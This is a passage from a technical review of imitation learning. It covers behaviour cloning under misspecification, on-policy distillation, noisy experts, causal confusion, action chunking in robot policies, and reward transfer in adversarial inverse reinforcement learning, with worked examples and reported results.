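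The demonstrations contain enough information to choose a good model. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, which compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole sequences, gets within a constant factor of the best model for sequences of any length. But it is far too slow for real networks, and they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple class of linear models.

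They also prove that any method which trains by adding up a separate loss for each token can do worse than the best model by a factor of order H. This covers some interactive methods, including Ross and Bagnell's forward training, so querying the expert does not fully solve misspecification. However, the best model in that construction is at a squared distance of only 2⁻ᴴ from the expert, and at H = 100 even a hundred times that distance is negligible. The failure of the ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also occurs when the mismatch is large enough to matter.

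Zhang and colleagues show that misspecification can hurt cloning even when H = 1, where errors cannot compound. Suppose a strong teacher gives the answer without showing the steps in 99% of its solutions and works through them in the other 1%. If a small student can learn only the second approach, only one demonstration in 100 is useful, so it needs about 100 times as many. In their experiments, a student that cloned the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the GSM8K maths problems scored well below its teacher's accuracy of over 95%.

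### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and at each point in it the teacher computes its own probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student then writes new answers. The teacher's labels are much easier to get than a human driver's, since the teacher can process a whole answer in one pass and doesn't get tired.

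The usual loss at each point is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σₐ π_θ(a) × log(π_θ(a) / π_T(a))

where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and the sum runs over possible next tokens. It heavily penalises tokens that the student likes and the teacher considers unlikely. It is more lenient when the student ignores some of the teacher's options, so a small student can concentrate on the behaviour it is able to copy. Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two roles and pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does.

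Researchers often attribute the method's success to a reduction in compounding errors, as in *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because distillation gave no advantage when the student could represent the teacher. They argue that distillation helps a student that cannot, provided the teacher's scores track correctness or depart from it only in ways the student cannot act on. For example, a teacher's preference for very short solutions does little harm if all the good solutions the student can produce are long.

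The choice of teacher can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two 7-billion-parameter teachers. On AIME mathematics competition problems, one teacher raised the student's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other only to 27.1%.

In distillation, the teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer, and training can become unstable, according to findings cited in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper offers a partial explanation by studying a student that learns from several teachers. Forward KL leads the student towards an ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL leads it towards a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1.

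Suppose an expert gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.99. If a second teacher gives both answers 0.5, the ordinary average for the correct answer is 0.75 and the geometric average is 0.91, so reverse KL, which produces the geometric average, preserves more of the expert's knowledge. If the second teacher is wrong and gives the correct answer only 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric average falls to 0.09. Di and colleagues note that the student's own starting point can act as the second teacher when training keeps the student close to it.

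### When the expert makes mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues still assume that the learner can represent the expert, but no longer assume that the expert is reliable. At each step, their noisy expert takes a clean expert's action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner has access only to the noisy expert, but the goal is to match the clean one.

If each step independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that a 100-step demonstration contains no corruption is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 169. At 200 steps it is about 1 in 28,500. A demonstration with a corrupted step can still be useful, because the steps before the first corruption are correct. But if the expert cannot recover from a corrupted step, the later steps contain nothing about the right path. In that case, only about one demonstration in 160 is still on the right path when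 it reaches step 100.

The theorem for offline learning has the same exponential form. For a deterministic clean expert and known noise, cloning that allows for the noise achieves

D² ≲ (1 + η) × (1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(|Π|/δ)/n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert, n is the number of demonstrations, and Π is the policy class. With η = 0 this is Foster and colleagues' result. With η = 0.05 and H = 100, the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2) is about 187. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, although their lower bound is smaller by roughly a factor of η.

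Expert labels on the learner's own states remove the exponential growth. Once the learner has worked out the correct actions for the first 99 steps, it can take them itself and ask the expert what to do at step 100, so the expert's mistakes at earlier steps no longer matter. Each answer is right at least 95% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers is right more than 99% of the time.

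Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for this, NAIL, needs a number of rounds of order

H² log|Π| / (ε_D² (1 − η)²)

to reach an expected D² of ε_D. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps therefore multiplies the number of rounds by four, whereas the offline bound grows 169-fold. If the clean expert is deterministic, a variant works without knowing the noise, and its bound does not depend on the horizon at all. It requires the correct action to stay more likely than any single wrong one.

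This condition fits random slips and typing errors better than bad habits, because a driver who cuts the same corner every time will repeat the mistake when asked again. The offline result is also a worst case, and it does not apply to noise injection, where the recorded labels are the actions the expert intended.

### Adding numbers and solving word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a task in which a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running total. The teacher was almost perfect before they added noise. With η = 0.2, each total had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit, and after the first wrong total every later one was random. About 0.29% of the teacher's solutions had no errors.

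Cloning failed to learn the task from three million noisy solutions, although nearly 9,000 of them should have been entirely correct. A practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free teacher, cloning learned the task faster than all the online methods, as expected from Foster and colleagues' theory.

Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher. It samples each token from the student's probabilities, whereas NAIL always takes the most likely one. Sampling adds mistakes, and in this setup the teacher's advice becomes random once the student's text contains a wrong total. Standard distillation would probably do better with a teacher that could correct such a mistake. Mild noise sped up cloning in some runs with shorter sums or less corruption, possibly because it showed the learner a wider range of situations.

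The other experiment used GSM8K. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which initially solved 9.09% of the test problems. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

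With the temperature-4 teacher, which never gets an answer right, cloning and standard distillation left the student at 0%, while NAIL raised it above its original 9.09%. NAIL can still learn from this teacher because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the best next token is still the most likely one, and because NAIL queries the teacher on the student's own text, which stays fairly coherent.

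With the temperature-1 teacher, every online method did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Noise may not be the main reason for this gap, because the student was about a quarter of the teacher's size and probably could not represent the teacher's policy. The teacher also wasn't clean in the theorem's sense, since only 53.64% of its training solutions were correct. The experiment therefore supports using the teacher on the student's own text, but it cannot separate the effect of an unreliable teacher from the effect of a student too small to copy it.

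## Are the failures due to compounding errors or to how policies use the past?

A learner can also fall short of the expert because the two have different information about the past. Drivers remember what they saw a few seconds ago, so a policy that sees only the present may be unable to tell what the driver would do next. A policy that also sees its own recent actions may learn to repeat them. Engineers often blame both failures on compounding errors, but the usual remedies for compounding do not always fix them.

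### The car that keeps braking

Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns from a person when to brake for a yellow light, and whose inputs include its own previous action. Suppose the driver switches between braking and accelerating once every four seconds, and the policy makes 25 decisions a second. Repeating the previous action then matches the driver on 99% of recorded steps. A policy that responds to the light but is wrong at random 3% of the time matches the driver on only 97%, so cloning selects the policy that repeats itself. On the road, that policy never changes its action, so if it starts by braking, it never stops braking. The policy that responds to the light corrects each of its mistakes a moment later.

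De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion. The policy relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it, such as the previous action or the brake light on the dashboard. The characteristic sign is that the policy performs worse when given more information.

They tested for this sign on MountainCar (a simple task of driving out of a valley), Hopper and three Atari games. One version of each task included the previous action, as an extra number or a small symbol in the corner of the screen. The other replaced the number with noise or left the screen unchanged. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations, and every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. On Pong, they had lower held-out error but scored worse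 in play.

They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra information was the car's own recent path:

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a great deal between runs, but all three driving measures got worse while the prediction got better.

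De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the expert uses. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. They do this either by asking the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the total rewards. On Hopper, the reward-based search took tens of episodes, while GAIL needed about 1,500 to do as well. DAgger needed tens of thousands of expert labels there to match the expert-query search, which used far fewer. However, the reward-based search requires the true reward, which an imitation learner does not normally have, and asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

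### Confusion or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues reply that these experiments have no confounder, in the technical sense of a hidden common cause, because the data include everything the expert acted on. With unlimited data covering every situation, cloning would therefore find the right rule. In the braking example, a policy can get the last 1% of steps right only by looking at the light, and then the previous action adds no useful information. They argue that a policy copies its last action because it has too little data, poor training or too limited a model, and that the copying does so much damage because the policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, which is covariate shift.

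As evidence, they cite how close carefully trained cloning came to the expert on standard tasks. They also added the previous action to the inputs on such tasks, again with 25 demonstrations each. On MountainCar, the average return was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it, so the harm that de Haan and colleagues had found on that task did not appear. But the return fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant. The returns varied too much for either drop to be conclusive, but these results don't show that the previous action is harmless.

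The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because de Haan and colleagues themselves describe causal confusion as an effect of the shift between training and deployment. In practice, they differ on whether to remove the misleading input or correct the shift. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) takes the first approach for policies that can infer their last action from several recent observations. Its method removes information about that action from the network's internal summary, without running the policy during training. Spencer and colleagues point out that in many of that paper's experiments, the same kind of network came close to DAgger even without the removal step. Qi and colleagues used a third approach, planning at deployment, in tests that also used the previous action as the misleading input.

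More data does not always stop a policy from copying its inputs. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) study a small network that corrects a large robot policy whose weights stay fixed. The small network learns from moments when a human operator takes over, and its target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the large policy's action is also one of its inputs, the small network can subtract it exactly and must then predict the operator's whole action by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary cloning for any dataset, so the small network gains nothing from the large policy's skill. They therefore withhold that input. The theorem shows only that the resulting policy is a cloned one, but the policy does badly because it is small and has few takeovers to learn from.

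### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

Spencer and colleagues concede that a real hidden cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens. In its simplest example, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, the learner receives a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the lever was correct. It can see everything that has happened so far, so it could work out the answer by trying the levers.

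Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the four others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The learner starts by pulling lever A at random, and the signal is negative. The signal alone makes A four times less likely to be correct than any other lever, so its probability is about 6%. But in the demonstrations, a pull of A is strong evidence for A, by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36, because the expert knew the answer. A cloned policy treats its own random pull as the same kind of evidence. Together, the two factors make A nine times more likely than any other lever, a probability of 69%. After a second pull of A and a second negative signal, the probability rises to 95%.

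The cloned policy gets stuck on its first guess even though it has learned the demonstrations perfectly. In one of Swamy and colleagues' settings, it was right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. Small changes can reverse the outcome. If the example's signal were wrong only 1% of the time, a negative signal would count 99 to 1 against A, which outweighs the factor of 36, and the learner would switch to another lever.

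Learners that practise avoid the problem because they discover that their own early actions carry no information about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues prove that these learners eventually match the expert's average reward per step, with or without expert labels, provided that the history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. Either condition can fail. For example, a longer history does not help if the hidden fact keeps changing and each value affects only a single step.

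When the expert used information that the learner cannot see, the failure is best described in causal terms, because the learner has to treat its past actions as its own interventions and not as evidence of what the expert knew. Spencer and colleagues' account fits the case where the learner's inputs contain everything the expert used. Errors compound in both cases, since an early mistake causes later ones, but when information is hidden, adding demonstrations of the same kind does not reduce the compounding.

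### Demonstrators who use memory

Many robot policies avoid copying their last action by using only the latest one or two camera frames, but they then lack the information about the past needed to imitate a demonstrator who uses memory. A demonstrator is Markovian if each action depends only on the present state, and non-Markovian if it also depends on the past. People are non-Markovian because they pause, count, and stick to plans that the cameras don't record.

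Suppose a person always waits ten steps before inserting a part, and nothing visible changes during the wait. A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell the first step from the tenth. In the data, the insertion follows one in ten of these steps, so the policy learns to insert with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Its average wait is right, but about 4% of its waits last more than 30 steps. Trained networks can do much worse, because they tend to output the same action for the same image and may wait until time runs out.

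Zeng and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that this is the main reason action chunking helps. A policy that plans the whole pause in advance and then executes the plan does not have to decide again halfway through. If it replans only every k steps, the chance that it replans at any particular ambiguous moment is roughly 1 in k. By contrast, the theory that chunking helps by stopping errors from growing does not involve the demonstrator's memory.

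To compare the explanations, they trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, using one set of demonstrations from people and another from a memoryless expert. Each policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. They varied how many of these actions the policy executed before replanning.

| Task | Memoryless expert | Other difference from the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Screwing a leg into a table | Script | None deliberately added |
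| Pushing a T-shaped block | Policy trained by RL | None deliberately added |
| Fitting a gear onto a shaft | Script | Noise in the expert's actions |
| Completing four kitchen chores | Script | Policy told the order of the chores |

With human data, success on every task rose and then fell as the policy executed more actions per plan. With memoryless experts, replanning after every action was best or nearly best, and success mostly declined as the policy executed more actions per plan. On the table task, Zeng and colleagues also gave the scripted expert hidden plans, pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Success then rose and fell as it had with human data.

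The table task is the most convincing test because it compares two versions of one script. The gear task is less clear because Zeng and colleagues added noise to its expert. They did so because uniformly perfect insertions would show the learner only a narrow set of states, which it could easily leave. The noise guards against compounding errors, so it may explain part of the improvement at short execution lengths. In the kitchen, the policy trained on memoryless data also had information that the policy trained on human data lacked.

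The failures support the memory explanation. Policies with frequent replanning hovered over the table leg, lined it up repeatedly, and never picked it up. In the kitchen, the arm moved toward one object, then turned to another just before reaching it. Each of these movements appears in the demonstrations.

### Using human takeovers to test for compounding

Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding directly, but only on the table task. If compounding were the reason to execute many actions at a time, reducing it should make frequent replanning the better choice.

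One test varied the number of demonstrations. With only 100 from the memoryless script, the best policy executed four actions before replanning, even though the script had no memory to imitate. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute before replanning fell only slightly. Compounding errors were therefore visible when data were scarce, but mattered less to this choice when there were more demonstrations.

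The other test used a partly automated form of HG-DAgger. In each round, they ran a policy until it failed 50 times. A person marked where each run went wrong, and the scripted expert took over from there. They added 40 successful corrections to the data and retrained. After three rounds, policies trained on the memoryless script did slightly better at short execution lengths relative to long ones, but policies trained on the script with memory showed no noticeable shift.

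The corrections fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, but not the endless lining-up. We would expect this if missing memory causes the lining-up, because the expert who gives the corrections also pauses and repeats movements for reasons that aren't in the policy's input. Expert labels on the states the policy reaches don't help if two identical inputs need different labels.

### Letting the policy see more of the past

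If missing memory is the problem, showing the policy more frames should reduce the need for chunking. On the table task with 200 human demonstrations, a policy that saw two frames did best when it executed six actions at a time. With 16 or 20 frames, it did best with one or two actions at a time. The other simulated tasks followed the same pattern.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two real tasks with a pair of robot arms: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle, and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. These tests varied only the number of frames and the number of actions executed, so they did not compare memoryless demonstrators with human ones. Each figure comes from 20 trials:

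| Frames seen | Actions executed | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

With so few trials, the difference between 75% and 90% could be chance. Executing eight actions works better than executing two when the policy receives two frames, but worse when it receives eight frames. This reversal is more persuasive because it appears on both tasks.

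The gain from a longer memory can be small. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with memory, the best long-memory policy on the table task succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best policy with two frames. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the gap could be due to chance. On one version of the block-pushing task, success fell substantially as the policy saw more of the past, and Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion. A longer memory can therefore reduce hesitation, but it can also bring back errors like that of the car that keeps braking.

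### Acting on old observations

Lazzati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memory with a different method, but found that it explains less. They used Libero-90, which has 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Their policies predicted a person's action best from an observation ten steps old, and any delay shorter than 18 steps was better than none. This suggests that people weren't reacting only to what they saw at that moment. Ten steps is about half a second in these recordings, so slow human reactions may be part of the reason.

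In one example, a robot must grasp a drawer handle and pull. The human demonstrators paused for several steps once the gripper reached the handle. A policy using only the current observation predicted their actions about as well as a delayed policy, except around this pause, where it did worse. Missing memory therefore raises the error on held-out demonstrations, whereas copying the last action makes that error misleadingly low.

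They then tested the delayed policies from their theory of chunking, which still choose a new action at every step. If chunking helps because it keeps a sequence of actions consistent, or because it reduces the number of decisions, these delayed policies should do worse. On Libero-90 they did better. On four tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, they recovered only part of the benefit:

| Success rate | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
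|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble effect. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. These predictions have partly different errors, like those of an ensemble of separately trained models. A policy can use all of them without chunking by choosing at random, at every step, how old an observation to act on. This random delay came close to chunking or beat it on every benchmark. On three real tasks with a robot arm, random delays matched chunking, while fixed delays generally fell short.

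An actual ensemble of separately trained chunking policies did better still, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. Averaging the predictions from different delays was more accurate than ordinary chunking, but it succeeded only 42.2% of the time on Tool Hang, far less than picking a delay at random. So more accurate prediction cannot be the whole benefit. The randomness itself may help, perhaps by freeing the arm where a more predictable policy would stay stuck.

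Lazzati and colleagues found that the improvement from chunking on Libero-90 tasks had little correlation with how much each task depended on memory. They measured this dependence by how much better an old observation predicted the person's action than the current observation did. On several tasks, chunking helped a lot even though the current observation predicted the action about as well as the old one. They conclude that chunking must also reduce compounding errors, as their theory predicts.

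The amount of data may explain why the two studies differ on how important memory is. Libero-90 has 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues themselves found a clear sign of compounding errors with 100. The amount of data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly, since a longer input takes more data to learn from.

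### The dispute over Tool Hang

The strongest evidence against the memory explanation is the Tool Hang experiment in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, where chunking helped even though the expert was deterministic and had no memory. Lazzati and colleagues' Tool Hang results are not evidence either way, because their demonstrations came from people.

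Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations without rerunning the experiment. One is that the learner had relatively little data, which made compounding worse. This fits their own result with 100 demonstrations and would mean that compounding was the cause.

The other is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs, they suggest, could make the remaining data look as if they came from an expert with memory. This is hard to reconcile with a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. Discarding its failures changes which states appear in the data but not the action recorded in any of them. It could still hurt the learner by removing states near the edge of failure, where the learner most needs guidance, but that would again be a problem of coverage and compounding. The Tool Hang result is therefore still evidence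 that chunking can help without hidden memory, at least when data are limited.

### How much is left for compounding

None of these experiments measures what share of failures compounding causes. Zeng and colleagues measured only its effect on the best number of actions to execute. If corrections raised success equally at every execution length, the best length would stay the same even if compounding had caused most of the failures. Compounding may well have caused the missed insertions that the corrections fixed.

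Lazzati and colleagues' results can be used to divide the benefit of chunking roughly into two parts. On Tool Hang, chunking raised success by 47 points, and a fixed delay raised it by 24, about half as much. The delay also gave about half the benefit of chunking on Transport, and nearly three-quarters on Can and Square. This part of the benefit involves both memory and compounding, because using an old observation reproduces human pauses and also avoids recent errors. They attribute the rest to the ensemble effect, although better predictions also leave fewer errors to compound.

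For policies that take only one or two frames as input and are trained on a few hundred human demonstrations, missing memory is probably the main reason that replanning at every step works badly. With 100 demonstrations or fewer, compounding errors have a clear effect even when the expert has no memory. Estimating the share of all failures due to compounding errors would require checking whether each failed run first went wrong in a familiar or an unfamiliar state. That work could start with the 1,500 failed runs in which Zeng and colleagues' annotator marked the first wrong step.

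## Does a learned reward still work when the dynamics change?

Many researchers expect IRL to have an advantage when the dynamics change, such as when the road is icy or the vehicle carries a heavier load, because the expert's goal may stay the same even if the right actions change. Gammelli and colleagues add that the expert's policy may be wrong for a robot with a different body, but that a learned reward could carry over from one robot to another.

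This argument only applies if someone retrains the policy under the new dynamics. A policy deployed without its reward maps states to actions, as a cloned policy does. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used GAIL to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to run. The policy was close to optimal on the normal ant, but it did not move the ant forward at all after they shrank and disabled two of its legs.

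Reused policies can also fail after milder changes. *FM-IRL* (2025) varied the starting and goal positions in a simulated hand-rotation task without changing the dynamics. With slightly more variation than in the demonstrations, GAIL's success rate fell from about 0.91 to nearly 0.5. The success rates of two policies trained without interaction fell only to about 0.82.

Retraining avoids this problem, but it works only if the learned reward is high for the right behaviour in the new environment too.

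### Why many rewards fit the same expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra demonstrators, even imperfect ones, can narrow the set of rewards that fit. But the set always includes a constant reward, which fits any expert.

Less obvious alternatives come from reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, and replace the reward r(s, a, s′) with

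r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the first step adds Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), the second adds Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), and so on. Almost everything cancels. If Φ is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₁) remains, and no action can change that. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and the demonstrations cannot show which Φ, if any, the learned reward contains.

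### A shaped reward that leads the wrong way

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Turning left leads to the goal and turning right leads to a dead end. The episode ends one step later. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the expert turns left.

Let Φ be 1 at the junction and in the goal, and 0 in the dead end and after the episode. With γ = 1, the shaped reward for turning left is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and for turning right it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. It is 0 in both the goal and the dead end. The shaped reward is therefore just a penalty for turning right. Now suppose that roadworks swap the two destinations:

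| Turn | Old destination | True return | Shaped return | New destination | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Goal | 1 | 0 | Dead end | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Dead end | 0 | −1 | Goal | 1 | −1 |

Both rewards favour turning left under the old dynamics. A robot retrained on the shaped reward under the new dynamics still turns left and ends up in the dead end.

The learned reward fails here because it depends on the state and action, so it contains the old road map. If the shaping term used the state the robot actually reached, it would change along with the roads, and the robot would correctly turn right.

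### Disentangled rewards and adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Their main theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, and that the environment links all its states. Two states are linked if a single step from some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, a learned reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true reward up to a constant and is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

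At the junction, a state-only reward cannot penalise turning right. It can account for the expert's behaviour only if it is higher in the goal than in the dead end, and that ordering is still correct after the roadworks. Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must be state-only. That claim is too strong if the reward may depend on the actual next state, and the junction is a counterexample.

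Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), modifies GAIL's discriminator so that it contains a separate reward. It trains two networks, g and h, and combines them as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy π and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D distinguishes the expert's transitions from the learner's.
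3. Improve the policy by RL on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

At the end, one keeps g as the reward, discards h, and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

If training succeeds, f becomes the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the optimal policy's usual choice in that state. Ignoring AIRL's bonus for random behaviour, the advantage at the junction is 0 for turning left and −1 for turning right, the same as the shaped reward that failed. The network h is meant to capture the shaping. In deterministic environments with a state-only true reward, g recovers that reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

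### The altered maze and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two control tasks. In the first, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze. After training, they changed the maze so that the point had to go right. The second was the ant with two disabled legs. They retrained a policy on each learned reward in the changed environment, but reused GAIL's policy without retraining it.

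On the ant, state-only AIRL averaged a return of 130.3 over five runs, compared with −58.8 for the GAIL policy. The retrained ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. RL on the true reward reached 315.5, so the learned reward recovered much, but far from all, of the task. In the maze, the GAIL policy averaged −29.9, and only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently.

AIRL differed from GAIL in both its reward and its chance to retrain, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. A better control is AIRL with a reward that depends on both state and action, retrained in the same way. Retraining alone was not enough, because with this reward the point in the maze went back along its old path, which was now blocked, and the ant did not move forward.

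Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On an unmodified HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, about half the 1,839.8 it scored without the restriction. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) consider the state-only assumption too strict for many tasks in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. For example, it rules out a penalty for jerky steering.

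They also describe a problem unrelated to dynamics. Late in adversarial training, the discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert from a policy that is nearly as good, and it may lose its ability to recognise a bad one. A new policy starts out bad, so it may receive misleading rewards even in the original environment. Their method combines discriminators from different stages of training and limits how much information about the next state they receive. On four simulated tasks, its rewards agreed better with the true reward than those of earlier adversarial methods.

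### A gap in the guarantee

Other researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's transfer results, and some blamed the linking condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state counterexample and replaces the condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix under the optimal policy. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the new condition, so the RL algorithm must be at fault. It reports much better transfer when the RL algorithm is PPO while AIRL learns the reward and SAC when the policy is trained in the new environment.

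The choice of algorithm may well matter, but the rank condition is not sufficient either. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that satisfies both conditions, yet the reward still fails to transfer. There are two states, and the true reward is 1 in the second. In the training environment, the agent moves to the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. Since actions have no effect, the expert acts at random, and every state-only reward explains this behaviour equally well, including the true reward with its sign reversed.

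In a new environment where actions affect what happens, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8. For comparison, a reward of 1 on every step would add up to 10. More demonstrations from the first environment would not help, because the expert had no influence over what happened there and the demonstrations therefore contain no information about the reward.

### When the learner never sees the expert's environment

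AIRL trains in the expert's environment before the dynamics change, but a car that learns from recordings of a different car cannot do this. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies maximum-entropy IRL in this situation, where the learner tries to match how often the expert visited each state but must do so under its own dynamics.

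For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' probabilities of each next state. Let d be the largest such total, which lies between 0 and 2. Let π₁ be the policy learned from an expert who demonstrates under the learner's dynamics, and π₂ the policy learned from an expert who demonstrates under different ones. Then

|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

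where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state and J is the discounted return under the learner's dynamics. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and d = 0.01, the bound is 99, although no policy can earn more than 100. A value of d = 0.01 means that an action's result differs in at most one case in 200, so the bound is useful only when the two environments are almost identical.

Their worked example shows how the loss arises. One action leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, with a reward of −1. The expert always takes the good action, but in the expert's environment that action fails 5% of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment, the good action never fails, so the learner has to choose the bad action in 5% of runs to match how often the expert visits each state.

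With γ = 0.99, copying the expert's bad luck reduces the return by 9.9 out of a possible 99, and the bound for the same case is 990. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the example supports only its proportionality to d, because the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ), whereas the bound grows with its square.

Their robust variant trains the learner against an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst action. If the opponent takes control 5% of the time in the example, it causes all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can match the expert while always choosing the good action itself. When the learner is deployed without the opponent, it loses nothing. The general guarantee is weaker than the original because it adds 2(1 − α)R_max/(1 − γ)² to the bound.

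Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grid tasks in which noise sometimes moved the agent to a random square. The noise affected up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's. Standard IRL got steadily worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version's performance stayed closer to that of a policy optimised for the true reward. When the expert had little noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse. The main comparison used the best of four opponent strengths for each task, but a practitioner would need at least a rough estimate of the mismatch to choose a strength.

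### Demonstrations from several environments

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different policies in a new environment, and that methods that pick one arbitrarily often fail there.

Watching experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity. At the junction, seeing the expert turn right after the roadworks would rule out the penalty for turning right. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the behaviour of two experts in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

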